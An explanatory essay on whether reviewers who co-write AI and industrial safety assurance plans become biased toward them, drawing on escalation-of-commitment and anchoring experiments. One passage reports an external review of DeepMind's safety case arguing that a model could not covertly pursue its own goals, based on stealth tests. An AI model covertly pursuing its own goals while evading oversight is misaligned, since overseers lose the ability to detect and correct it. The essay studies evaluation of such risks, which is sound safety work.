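# Reviewer commitment to assurance plans they helped write

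## What it means for a reviewer to help write an assurance plan

Developers of reactors, aircraft, medicines or advanced AI systems usually have to persuade a reviewer that their product is safe. The reviewer judges whether the developer has shown enough, and may be a government regulator, a hired assessor or an outside research group. Reviewers often begin work well before the product is finished. They comment on the tests proposed in the developer's assurance plan, suggest better ones and agree what result will count as success. The same people may later have to decide whether those tests were good enough, and having helped write the plan may make them reluctant to find it inadequate.

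### Safety cases and assurance plans

The central document in this kind of review is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

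Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other hazardous industries followed, partly because fixed design rules had not pushed developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few AI developers have begun to use safety cases, but only for partial or specific risks.

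An assurance plan sets out which tests, thresholds and arguments the developer will use to show that its system is safe. It is fixed before the results are in, so it resembles a safety case with blanks where the results will go.

Developers and reviewers have practical reasons to settle such a plan early. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines reactor designs before construction because designers can change a proposal far more easily than a half-built plant, and because early engagement reduces the developer's uncertainty. Speed is another reason. The ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* describes how the British nuclear regulators are using lessons from recent early engagement to streamline the assessment of reactor designs, and are working towards completing each assessment within two years.

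Early agreement can also produce better tests. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes how a drug company can ask the American medicines regulator to agree to the design and size of a trial before it begins. The FDA considers early discussion especially important when a trial has unfamiliar features, such as a new measure of whether the drug works. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly for starting early. They say that in established practice, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a system's development, whereas AI developers have tended to justify safety only when a model is ready for release.

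*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work late involvement can add. The reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had already published. Six people spent about four person-months on a single round of comments, much of it reconstructing material they did not have, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm. They note that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material. They leave open what a faster review cycle would mean for involving reviewers earlier.

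### Meeting the plan and having an adequate plan

Once the results are in, a reviewer has to judge whether the system met the plan and whether the plan was adequate, meaning that meeting it would show the system is safe.

Safety engineers have long treated these as separate duties. *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from the ISA Working Group, a British group of safety specialists, defines the independent assessor's role as judging both whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. Buhl and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. Developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They say a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also justify the framework by explaining why a system below the thresholds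 is safe enough to release. The FDA also makes the two judgments separately, so a company can run a trial exactly as agreed and still fail to win approval.

The DeepMind review shows how far the answers can differ. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, in part because the model did poorly on tests of stealth. Barrett and colleagues found that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that mattered, that the model lacked such stealth in actual use. Both judgments relied on the same scores, but the second also depended on how well the reviewers thought the tasks represented actual use.

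Commitment to a plan is a greater threat to a reviewer's judgment of whether the plan was adequate than to their judgment of whether the system met it. Checking whether a system met the plan often means comparing a score with a threshold. A reviewer who shades that comparison has to misstate something others can check, although borderline results and disputed test runs leave limited room for favour. Adequacy depends on how well a set of tasks represents the world. Competent people differ on that, so a lenient answer is easy to defend. The reviewer also has more at stake personally when judging adequacy, because the developer is responsible if the system fails the test, while anyone who helped write the plan is partly responsible if it was inadequate.

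### An example: testing a model's hacking ability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks much worse. The argument starts with a specific danger, for instance that the model raises a person without hacking skills to the level of an apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, commonly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They then set a threshold, ideally by measuring how people at different skill levels perform on the same tasks. The developer needs separate evidence that the tasks are good proxies and that the threshold is in the right place.

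Suppose a reviewer proposes 40 capture-the-flag tasks to a developer and says the model should pass if it solves fewer than 12, the number the reviewer expects an apprentice to solve. The developer adopts both the tasks and the pass mark, and the model solves 7 and passes. Weeks later, an outside team reports that the model finds many more weaknesses when it can use a debugger, a program that runs other software step by step and shows what is happening inside it. Real attackers use debuggers all the time, but none of the 40 tasks provided one.

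Nobody disputes that the model met the plan. The reviewer must now decide whether to admit that their own plan was inadequate, which would be awkward and would mean new tasks and a delay for the developer.

The evidence should be taken seriously, because Goemans and colleagues point out that tools and supporting software can dramatically improve a model's performance and that a thorough test should include them. But letting the verdict stand is also defensible, since the same researchers note that a cautious threshold can allow for some later improvement, and 7 is comfortably below 12. Accepting the plan is correct if the margin is large enough; otherwise the reviewer has issued a false pass, meaning the acceptance of an inadequate plan or argument. A reviewer who judged the margin honestly and one who was defending their own work could write exactly the same paragraph in a review.

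### Degrees of co-writing

A reviewer co-writes an assurance plan by contributing to its content in any way, from making a recommendation that the developer adopts to drafting the plan jointly. Reviewers can also be involved in lighter ways that don't count as co-writing, and they can commit to a plan without having written any of it.

| What the reviewer does | In the hacking example | What ties the reviewer to the plan |
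|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Explains what a published standard means by a realistic task | Very little; the developer decides how to use the answer |
| Objects | Rejects the developer's first task set as too narrow and gives reasons | The belief that the revised set has cured the problem |
| Recommends | Proposes the 40 tasks and the pass mark of 12 | The choices at issue are the reviewer's own |
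| Drafts | Writes the passage arguing that the tasks represent real attacks | Both the choices and the reasoning behind them |
| Signs | Formally agrees that the plan is adequate | A recorded position that others have relied on |

British practice distinguishes between objecting and recommending. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) accepts that an assessor who finds some of the safety work unacceptable should say why, and may give general advice. Froome calls it a classic problem when the developer then asks the assessor to rewrite the unsatisfactory passage. The assessor should decline, because rewriting it would mean taking ownership of part of the argument, but can point to published standards or similar projects to show how to do the job. In the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), the test is whether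 the advice would suit any broadly similar project. Assessors can therefore explain how to interpret a standard, but may compromise their independence if they tell the developer which design option to choose or how to deal with a particular hazard. The group's earlier guidance quotes the reason given to British defence projects, which is that assessors who advise acquire "an interest in the success of the advice".

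By that standard, the reviewer in the hacking example went too far by proposing the tasks and the pass mark. But these rules come from practitioners' experience, not from measurements of how much each kind of help distorts later verdicts.

The line is also hard to maintain. A reviewer who rejects every pass mark above 12 has in effect chosen 12, even without recommending it. Demand for advice also rises when standards are loose. Froome observed that standards that state a goal and leave the method to the developer need much more interpretation than prescriptive ones. AI safety cases are at the loose end because their methods are still unsettled.

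Signing, unlike the other forms of involvement, can restrict the reviewer by rule. Once the FDA has agreed to the critical elements of a trial, it will not change its position on them unless a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the product's safety or effectiveness is identified after the trial begins. Companies need that assurance for the agreement to be worth having, but it means that an official who leaves a doubtful plan in place may be following the agreement's terms without any psychological attachment to the plan.

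### Four explanations of a lenient verdict

If reviewers who help write plans approve them more often, that alone would not show that commitment is the cause.

A plan may be better because its reviewer helped write it. A competent reviewer who joins early should remove weak tests and badly placed thresholds, which is the purpose of early involvement. The resulting plans should deserve more approvals, so raw approval rates are nearly useless as evidence of bias.

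Money and career concerns may also influence a reviewer. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that auditors depend on the organisations they audit, which hire, pay and can dismiss them. Froome describes a milder version in safety work, where assessors may hesitate to pursue an issue if they believe the project paying them disapproves of their activities. This pressure applies to paid reviewers whether or not they wrote any of the plan.

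Months of joint work can also make the reviewer and developer friends. In *Independence and Safety*, an essay on oversight of self-driving cars, Koopman lists close personal relationships separately from the fear of dismissal as something that can compromise a reviewer. Froome considers a spirit of co-operation between assessor and developer essential to the work, so some warmth is hard to avoid.

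The remaining explanation for leniency is the reviewer's commitment to the plan itself. Koopman lists a feeling of ownership as a separate threat and concludes that an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but should not do both. Accountants call the corresponding danger the self-review threat. If this explanation is right, reviewers who helped write a plan should be lenient toward it even if they earn nothing from the developer and have never met its staff, and a colleague on the same pay who did not help write it should be less lenient.

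The explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Changing who pays the reviewer doesn't address pride of authorship. Replacing the reviewer with a stranger removes the influence of both friendship and authorship, but it also loses someone who knows the plan well. If co-written plans are better, any remedy that keeps reviewers out of the drafting makes safety worse.

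### An experiment that would isolate commitment

To separate commitment from the rest, researchers must give all reviewers the same flawed plan, assign authorship at random, show everyone the same later evidence, and count false passes. The hacking example shows how they could do this.

The researchers would recruit experienced reviewers, pay them all the same flat fee, keep them away from any developer, and randomly choose which of them write plans. Each writer would assemble a hacking test from a catalogue of tasks that contains nothing involving a debugger, so every plan would have the same gap. The researchers would then give each finished plan to one other reviewer, who would have as long to study it as the writer had. Both would receive the same report about debuggers and have to declare the plan adequate or inadequate.

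Since the plans in the two groups are identical, writers cannot approve more of them because theirs are better. Equal pay and the absence of a developer deal with dependence and friendship. The effect of authorship is then a subtraction:

effect = (share of writers who pass the flawed plan) − (share of non-writers who pass it)

A positive number could also arise because non-writers are too harsh on other people's work. To test this, a further set of reviewers should draw on a catalogue that does include debugger tasks, which makes the outside report irrelevant to their plans. Rejecting a plan because of that report is then a mistake, and the researchers can check whether non-writers make it more often than writers. Using a catalogue may also cause the experiment to understate how strongly people defend a plan that is wholly their own, because writers can blame whoever compiled the catalogue.

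Such a study would need roughly a hundred reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false passes from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. It would not be feasible for each of them to conduct a review on the scale of the DeepMind one, so a realistic version would have to use a short, simplified case.

The closest existing work studies internal auditors, who check a company's controls from within. Barr-Pulliam (2019) describes a two-stage experiment that Plumlee published in 1985 in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*. Practising auditors designed a control system for a hypothetical firm, then reviewed either their own system or someone else's. Those who reviewed their own thought the controls were stronger and the malfunctions less severe. Church and Schneider (1992) tested for the same effect in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal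 Control System Design?* but found that auditors who had taken part in the design kept their objectivity.

A control system resembles an assurance plan in that both specify in advance which checks should catch problems. But Plumlee's auditors created their own systems, so the two groups may not have been judging work of equal quality. Rating how serious a malfunction seems is also fairly different from deciding to approve an inadequate plan.

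## Escalation of commitment to an earlier decision

Plumlee's auditors judged control systems more favourably when they had designed the systems themselves. Psychologists and management researchers have studied similar behaviour for fifty years as escalation of commitment, which means persisting with or defending a failing choice because one made it. In most of their experiments, participants invest imaginary money. In a smaller number, participants rate someone they earlier picked for a job, which is closer to what a reviewer does when new evidence casts doubt on a plan.

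### Staw's 1976 experiment

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, published the classic demonstration in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. In the study, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each played a finance officer at a company with falling earnings. The company's directors had decided to spend an extra $10 million on developing the products of one of two divisions, consumer or industrial. One group of students chose the division and briefly justified the choice in writing. The other group learned that someone else had already chosen.

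Both groups then saw five years of results. Some students read that the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and the rest read the reverse. Staw had fixed these results in advance, so they did not depend on which division the student had picked. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked, and Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

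| Who made the first choice | Average given after bad results | Average given after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Responsibility for the first decision affected funding mainly when the decision had turned out badly. After bad results, students who had made the decision gave the chosen division $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the decision. The gap was $0.83 million after good results.

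A large second investment can be reasonable, since a struggling division may have the most to gain from new products. The gap between the two groups' investments suggests bias, because both groups read the same history and saw the same figures.

The steps correspond loosely to the hacking example. Recommending the 40 tasks is like making the first investment, the report about debuggers is like the bad news, and the verdict on the plan is like the second allocation. But Staw's students never had to say whether the first decision had been a good one. A student could think it was poor and still spend more in the hope of rescuing it, whereas a reviewer who passes an inadequate plan does nothing to repair it.

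### Why people persist

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People whose chosen division is failing can admit a mistake or keep funding the division in the hope that their choice will eventually look right. In his account, they keep funding it to protect their view of themselves as competent. People who inherited the choice have no mistake of their own to admit, so they lack this motive.

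Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offered a simpler account in 2009, which *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) summarises. People who choose for themselves usually get the option they prefer, while people who inherit a choice often get one they would have turned down. The choosers may invest more after bad news only because they still think their option has better prospects. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured these preferences and found that the preferences accounted for the whole effect of responsibility.

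The best-known attempt to weigh the causes against each other is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. It found that preferring the initial option had a small positive effect on escalation, which Sleesman and colleagues considered too weak to account fully for the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants made the first decision themselves and studies that merely assigned it to them. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that this result also fits poorly with self-justification, because making a decision ought to bind people more than being told by an experimenter that they are responsible for it.

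The same difficulty would affect the plan-writer experiment proposed earlier. Writers would pick tasks they believed in, while the other reviewers would judge someone else's selection, so the effects of authorship and honest preference would be hard to distinguish. Researchers could ask everyone to rate the plan before the debugger report arrives, then compare writers and non-writers who had rated it equally. This would separate the two effects but hide any liking for the plan that came from writing it.

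Loss framing can explain escalation without relying on pride. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory holds that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, which makes people willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a manager who has spent $10 million on a failing project can either accept that loss or spend another $10 million for a 30% chance of recovering everything. Continuing has the larger expected loss, 0.7 × $20 million = $14 million. But if the pain of a loss grows with, say, its square root, stopping hurts by √10 ≈ 3.16 and continuing hurts on average by 0.7 × √20 ≈ 3.13. The manager continues, and so would a successor who saw the $10 million as a loss.

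Experiments give some support to the idea that escalation depends on whether outcomes are described as losses. In 1995 Rutledge had groups of three act as finance executives and described the outcomes to some as savings and to others as losses. Both responsibility and the description affected how much the groups reinvested, and responsibility mattered more when the outcomes were described as losses. However, Schoorman and colleagues found in 1994 that the description made a difference only when participants had little background information. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) reworked Staw's design using standard experimental economics methods. It found that people's reaction to bad news depended on whether the news came with a financial loss and whether they had made the investment themselves.

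People can stay committed to a decision they privately accept was bad in order to protect their reputation, since changing course reveals the mistake to others. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs a further test. People may also persist because they expect to regret giving up. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* (Wong and Kwong, 2007) reports four studies in which this expectation increased escalation beyond the effect of responsibility.

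The wish to finish is another possible cause, and it is difficult to distinguish from a sensible decision to continue. A project that costs $10 million and will be worth $3 million is not worth starting, but once the company has spent $8 million, it should pay the last $2 million. An experiment can show an irrational urge to finish only if it holds constant the remaining cost and the finished project's value.

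*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary. Some of the escalation may also come from how people evaluate new information after a bad result. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in which information people looked for.

### How well the effect has replicated

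*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) is the clearest failure to reproduce Staw's result. The study used a Polish translation of Staw's scenario and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave a division about the same amount whether or not they had chosen it themselves (p = 0.83), and bad results did not change that (p = 0.70 for the combination of personal choice and bad results that defines escalation). They gave more to divisions that had done well, whereas in Staw's averages the divisions that had done badly received more.

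The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) between two groups. But the most important comparison involves only the participants who received bad news, roughly half of the sample. For that comparison, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, so the study could well have missed a smaller effect.

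The replication also left out the written justification that Staw's students had to give for their first choice. Białek and colleagues reasoned that explicit justification was not part of Staw's hypothesis, and that explaining a choice might improve the Polish participants' memory of the case. A reviewer who recommends a test normally gives reasons for it, often in writing. If written reasons help commit people to a decision, the replication removed the part of Staw's procedure that most resembles a reviewer's work.

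*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) later repeated Staw's experiment with more favorable results, reporting partial support for the original findings. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

Other attempts have also given mixed results. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated only the condition in which people had made the choice and then received bad news, and found no escalation. Participants with some personality types cut the failing division's funds, while others divided the money about evenly. Białek and colleagues list further studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. The entry for *Knee-Deep in the Big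 Muddy* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications includes the failed Polish study and a 2022 study with mixed results on handing responsibility to someone else.

Studies with more realistic stakes are rarer. In 1998 Kirby and Davis had participants run a small imaginary company by solving anagrams. When told that the company's strategy was failing, those who had chosen it themselves invested more in continuing it. The participants thought their profits would buy raffle tickets, but everyone received the same number, and the bad news about the strategy was false.

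The evidence supports a tendency to escalate commitment to an earlier decision in some settings but not in others. Staw's gap of $3.64 million is probably a poor guide to the usual size of the effect, because a larger study using nearly the same scenario found no gap. The investment experiments don't provide enough support for predicting that any particular reviewer will defend a failing plan.

### Rating someone one has chosen

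A reviewer's verdict is more like a rating than an investment. The rater only judges how good an earlier choice looks given what has happened since, and spends nothing and has no project to rescue.

In an experiment that Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman published in 1982, participants played a vice-president of a large retail company. Some chose which of three employees to promote to store manager, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was performing badly. Those who had chosen the manager themselves recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits.

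The forecasts are the most interesting result for plan review. A generous pay rise might only express sympathy, but a sales forecast can turn out wrong. A reviewer who judges a plan adequate is also predicting that a system which meets the plan will be safe in use.

But Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, point out that the experiment could not show whether the choosers were too generous or the others too harsh, and that the ratings had no consequences for anyone. The choosers were also rating the candidate they had liked best, which could explain part of the gap.

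In 1988, Schoorman studied how supervisors in a large public-sector organisation rated their own employees. Supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision and agreed with it gave higher ratings than supervisors who had not taken part. Those who had taken part and disagreed gave lower ratings, although this effect was weaker. If the same holds for plans, a reviewer who objected to a plan and lost the argument may later be too hard on it. The study found this pattern among experienced people at work, but it had no outside measure of how well the employees performed, so the supervisors may simply have been good at recognising who would do well under them.

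Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, tested whether the bias comes from overrating the chosen candidate or underrating the rejected one. In a first session, 210 participants acted as supervisors and chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a second session, each participant rated the performance of the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or someone whose application they had never seen. Participants inflated their ratings of the chosen candidate but did not mark down the rejected one.

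One doubt about the proposed experiment with plan writers was that a gap between writers and non-writers might arise because non-writers are too severe. In this study, however, the error came from participants who were too generous to the candidate they had chosen. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, since participants had studied the rejected candidate's application too, and this did not improve their view of that candidate.

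Angelovski and colleagues added an outside standard and real payments. In each session, six job-seekers filled in a personality questionnaire, and five managers each recommended one of them for hiring. Each manager then received three employees: the one they had recommended, one they had passed over and one the experimenters had assigned from the start. The employees read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it. The managers and three outside experts rated the answers, and the researchers measured bias as the difference between a manager's rating and the experts'.

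The experiment had four versions. In the basic version, managers received a fixed 12 euros, and their ratings affected only the employees' pay. In the others, managers had a financial stake in performance, were paid for accuracy, or did the employees' task themselves first. Managers showed bias in every version, either in favour of people they had recommended or against people they had passed over. A personality questionnaire is a poor guide to how well someone will analyse a business case, so it is hard to argue that the managers were sensibly relying on what they already knew.

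The financial stakes and the experience of doing the task made managers less lenient towards both groups. A gap remained, but the bias shifted from excessive generosity to the people they had recommended towards excessive severity to the people they had passed over. That shift would improve safety review, because whether a reviewer issues a false pass depends on how generous they are to their own plan, not on how harsh they would have been to someone else's.

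Managers who did better at the task themselves were more biased, which the researchers tentatively attributed to overconfidence. In three of the four versions, co-workers who had played no part in the hiring also favoured the managers' choices, so a colleague's opinion may not correct the first one.

### Abandoning sound choices too early

People responsible for a choice may be too slow to abandon it, but *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* suggests that handing the judgment to someone else creates an error of its own. The researchers designed a game based on poker in which players repeatedly decide whether to spend points to reveal another card or quit and keep the rest. A computer can calculate the chance of losing at every stage, so the researchers could compare players' decisions in equally promising positions.

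In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each and could earn a bonus of up to 7.80 euros. The computer made the early investments in half of the rounds, and the players made every decision in the other half. Players were more likely to continue after their own investments than after the computer's, even when the researchers accounted for the chance of losing. They also tended to quit more in later stages. That doesn't fit a growing wish to finish, but players also had a good reason to stop because each card cost twice as much as the one before.

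Players in the first experiment who had paid for a card presumably liked their hand, so preference could again explain why they continued. The second and third experiments therefore measured preferences. Liking the initial investment and being responsible for it each made players more likely to continue. In the third experiment, describing the outcomes as losses also made them more likely to continue.

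Players who had made the earlier investments themselves persisted too long with bad hands, while players who had not were more likely to quit good ones. Overall, responsibility for the investments still made decisions worse. Players were more likely to continue after their own investments than after those of an algorithm that played optimally, so good hands alone do not explain their extra persistence.

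Rejecting an adequate plan is a reviewer's equivalent of quitting too early. Suppose reviewers take a second look at 100 plans, 20 of them inadequate. Reviewers who wrote the plans pass 8 of the inadequate ones and reject 8 of the 80 adequate ones. Detached reviewers pass only 4 inadequate plans but reject 16 adequate ones, so they make 20 mistakes to the writers' 16. Detachment is still the better policy if a false pass does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection, because it prevents 4 false passes and adds 8 wrongful rejections. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for safety plans. Detachment is easily worthwhile where a false pass could contribute to a catastrophe and a wrongful rejection means a few weeks of new tests, but the case for it is less clear for a medicine that patients urgently need.

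### What applies to a reviewer

A reviewer has spent none of their own money on the plan, so explanations of escalation that depend on financial loss should be weaker here. They may still apply in part, because the developer may have spent months running the agreed tests, and a sympathetic reviewer could come to see rejection as wasting that work. The wish to finish may also matter when a review has dragged on and only a signature remains.

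Self-justification applies more directly. The hacking reviewer was asked to choose the tasks and the pass mark because of their supposed expertise, and the debugger report suggests that they overlooked a tool real attackers routinely use. Admitting the oversight would cost them no money, but it would call their expertise into question. The rating experiments suggest that this is enough to make a reviewer favour their own plan, since people favoured their own selections even when they had invested nothing in them.

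Concern for reputation could make a reviewer either more or less lenient toward a plan they signed. The reviewer may not want to contradict a position that others have relied on. But once an outside team has published evidence of a serious gap, defending the plan may look worse than correcting it. Concern for reputation is most likely to make a reviewer lenient when only the reviewer knows about the problem, or when outsiders cannot easily tell that it is serious.

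The size of the bias in reviewers is hard to judge from these experiments. Most of them used students or other volunteers, who made one quick choice from a short list. A professional reviewer may have more practice at changing their mind, but they have also worked on the plan for longer and their career is tied to the result. The rating experiments also involved judging people, and a manager may feel a loyalty to a new employee that a reviewer would not feel towards a set of capture-the-flag tasks.

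Most experiments also measured a shift on a scale, whereas a reviewer often has to say yes or no. Suppose a reviewer scores plans from 0 to 10 for adequacy and passes those that reach 6. If co-writing adds one point to the score, it changes the verdict only on plans that deserved at least 5 but less than 6. The bias is therefore most dangerous where many plans fall close to the passing score, or where the standard for passing is vague, as in the hacking example.

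## How reviewers read evidence against a plan they support

A reviewer who helped write a plan can stay too confident in it in three ways. They may not look for evidence against it. They may find or receive such evidence but give it too little weight. Or the evidence may not exist, because the plan left out the test that would have produced it. In the hacking example, the reviewer receives the debugger report without asking for it, so the remaining danger is giving it too little weight. Before that, the danger was that none of the 40 tasks would ever produce evidence about debuggers.

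### What happens when a reviewer discounts each finding

Suppose a reviewer puts the odds that a plan is adequate at 4:1, or 80%. Outside researchers then report a problem that is four times as likely to come up if the plan is inadequate as if it is adequate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the reviewer should divide the odds by 4. After a second, independent finding of the same strength, the reviewer should divide them by 4 again, which leaves 1:4, or 20%. A reviewer who only halves the odds each time ends up at 1:1, or 50%.

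| Contrary findings so far | Reviewer who divides the odds by 4 | Reviewer who divides the odds by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 50% | 67% |
| Two | 20% | 50% |
| Three | 6% | 33% |
| Four | 1.5% | 20% |

The discounting reviewer needs four findings to become as doubtful as the even-handed reviewer is after two. Their confidence has still fallen from 80% to 50%, and they could point to that as proof of an open mind.

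Mixed evidence can make reviewers more confident in a plan they already support. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 4:1, or 80%, in the plan's favour. They give full weight to a supporting finding, which raises the odds to 16:1, but only halve the odds after an equally strong finding against the plan. They finish at 8:1, or 89%, whereas an even-handed reviewer would return to 80%.

The starting odds already express the reviewer's confidence in the plan, so a reviewer who also discounts a finding because it is surprising counts that confidence twice. This is true even though surprising reports are often more likely to be mistaken.

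Whether the discount changes the verdict depends on how confident the reviewer is at the start and how confident they need to be. Neither 20% nor 50% confidence is enough for a plan on which safety depends. But a reviewer who starts at 99% and needs at least 95% would end at 86% after reading two findings even-handedly and reject the plan, or at 96% after discounting them and pass it. Someone who chose the tests is probably more likely than an outsider to start that high.

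### Searching for evidence and judging it

Many escalation researchers believed that people responsible for a failing choice avoid evidence against it. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt traced this belief mostly to one 1987 study by Conlon and Parks with only 12 participants in each condition. In that study, people responsible for a failing investment asked for information about the project's past more often than about its prospects, and Conlon and Parks took this as a sign of self-justification. But the item these people requested most was a report on why earlier projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone might sensibly want before deciding what to do next.

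Schultze and colleagues ran four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen, using versions of Staw's investment scenario. In the first, with 269 students, some participants could request one of four expert statements about the original investment, two defending it and two calling it a mistake. When the investment had done badly, 39% of those who had made it asked for a supportive statement, against 30% of those who had inherited it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and most people in both groups asked for a critical statement.

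The second experiment was designed to make a biased search more likely. All 204 students received bad results, and those who had chosen the investment believed that the researchers would show their photograph and their decisions at a scientific conference. Participants could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which recommended further investment. They read 5.8 on average, split almost evenly between the two sides whether or not they had made the first choice. But those who had made it reinvested €10.0 million, against €8.6 million for those who had not.

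In the third experiment, 164 students each picked four reports out of eight and rated their credibility, their relevance and the author's expertise from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had read the same reports without making any investment decision. They then calculated how far each participant leaned towards the reports that favoured reinvesting. Participants responsible for the failing choice leaned that way by 0.40 points on average, while the others showed almost no lean (−0.01). Again, neither group had been selective in what they read.

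A gap of 0.4 points is modest, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations. But when the researchers controlled for the ratings, the link between responsibility and reinvestment shrank by about a third, so the rest of the effect must have other causes.

However, participants might have decided to reinvest first and then marked down the opposing reports to justify it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore gave 204 students two reports on each side and varied how good the arguments were. One weak report cited Mongolia and Tibet as markets that had failed to provide a boost. Participants invested €9.8 million when the favourable reports were strong and €7.5 million when they were weak, so they were clearly using what they read. This makes it more plausible that biased ratings affected the investment, although the researchers varied the quality of the reports and not the bias itself.

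The gap between the two groups appeared again, at 0.48 points, but this time participants responsible for the choice leaned towards reinvesting by 0.17 points, which was not reliably different from zero. The others leaned against it by 0.31 points, which was reliably different from zero. The researchers suggest that their comparison group may have been slightly too favourable to the opposing reports, which would make both scores too low. Even so, the experiments support the claim that the two groups read the same evidence differently more firmly than the claim that the people responsible were the ones who misread it.

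People can search for evidence fairly and still judge it unfairly, because judging is harder to control than searching. Schultze and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to be objective can easily search fairly by picking equal numbers of items from each side. Earlier research found that people pay more attention to information that conflicts with their beliefs and so notice more of its weaknesses, possibly without realising that they are treating the two sides differently.

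If plan reviewers behave in the same way, their files will not reliably show whether they were fair. A file might show that the reviewer obtained the debugger report, read it closely and listed four real problems with its method. The reviewer would still be biased if they had never examined the original 40 tasks as closely, but they could sincerely believe that the plan had survived a fair test. Staw's self-justification account, by contrast, assumes that people see that things are going badly.

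The finding about search is harder to apply to plan review. Participants knew that reports on both sides existed and only had to pick from a list. To discover the gap in the hacking test, a reviewer would have had to think of debuggers and then ask the developer to pay for more testing. People may be less willing to commission a critical report than to read one.

### Peer reviewers and their first scores

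A reviewer might also resist new evidence simply because they have already given an opinion. Psychologists call the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little anchoring. Scientific peer review is one place to look for it, because reviewers often score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then revise their score. At the 2016 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, fewer than 10% of reviews changed score after the authors replied. That figure alone can't show anchoring, since many replies may not have justified a change.

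*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the new evidence was clearly good. In the trial, 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, reviewed an invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Half saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. The experimenter blamed a technical fault because reviewers who thought the authors had made a mistake might reasonably have held it against them.

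| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, after revision | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant difference on either measure between the revised scores and those of reviewers who saw the working chart from the start (p = 0.61 for both). If the reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed lower.

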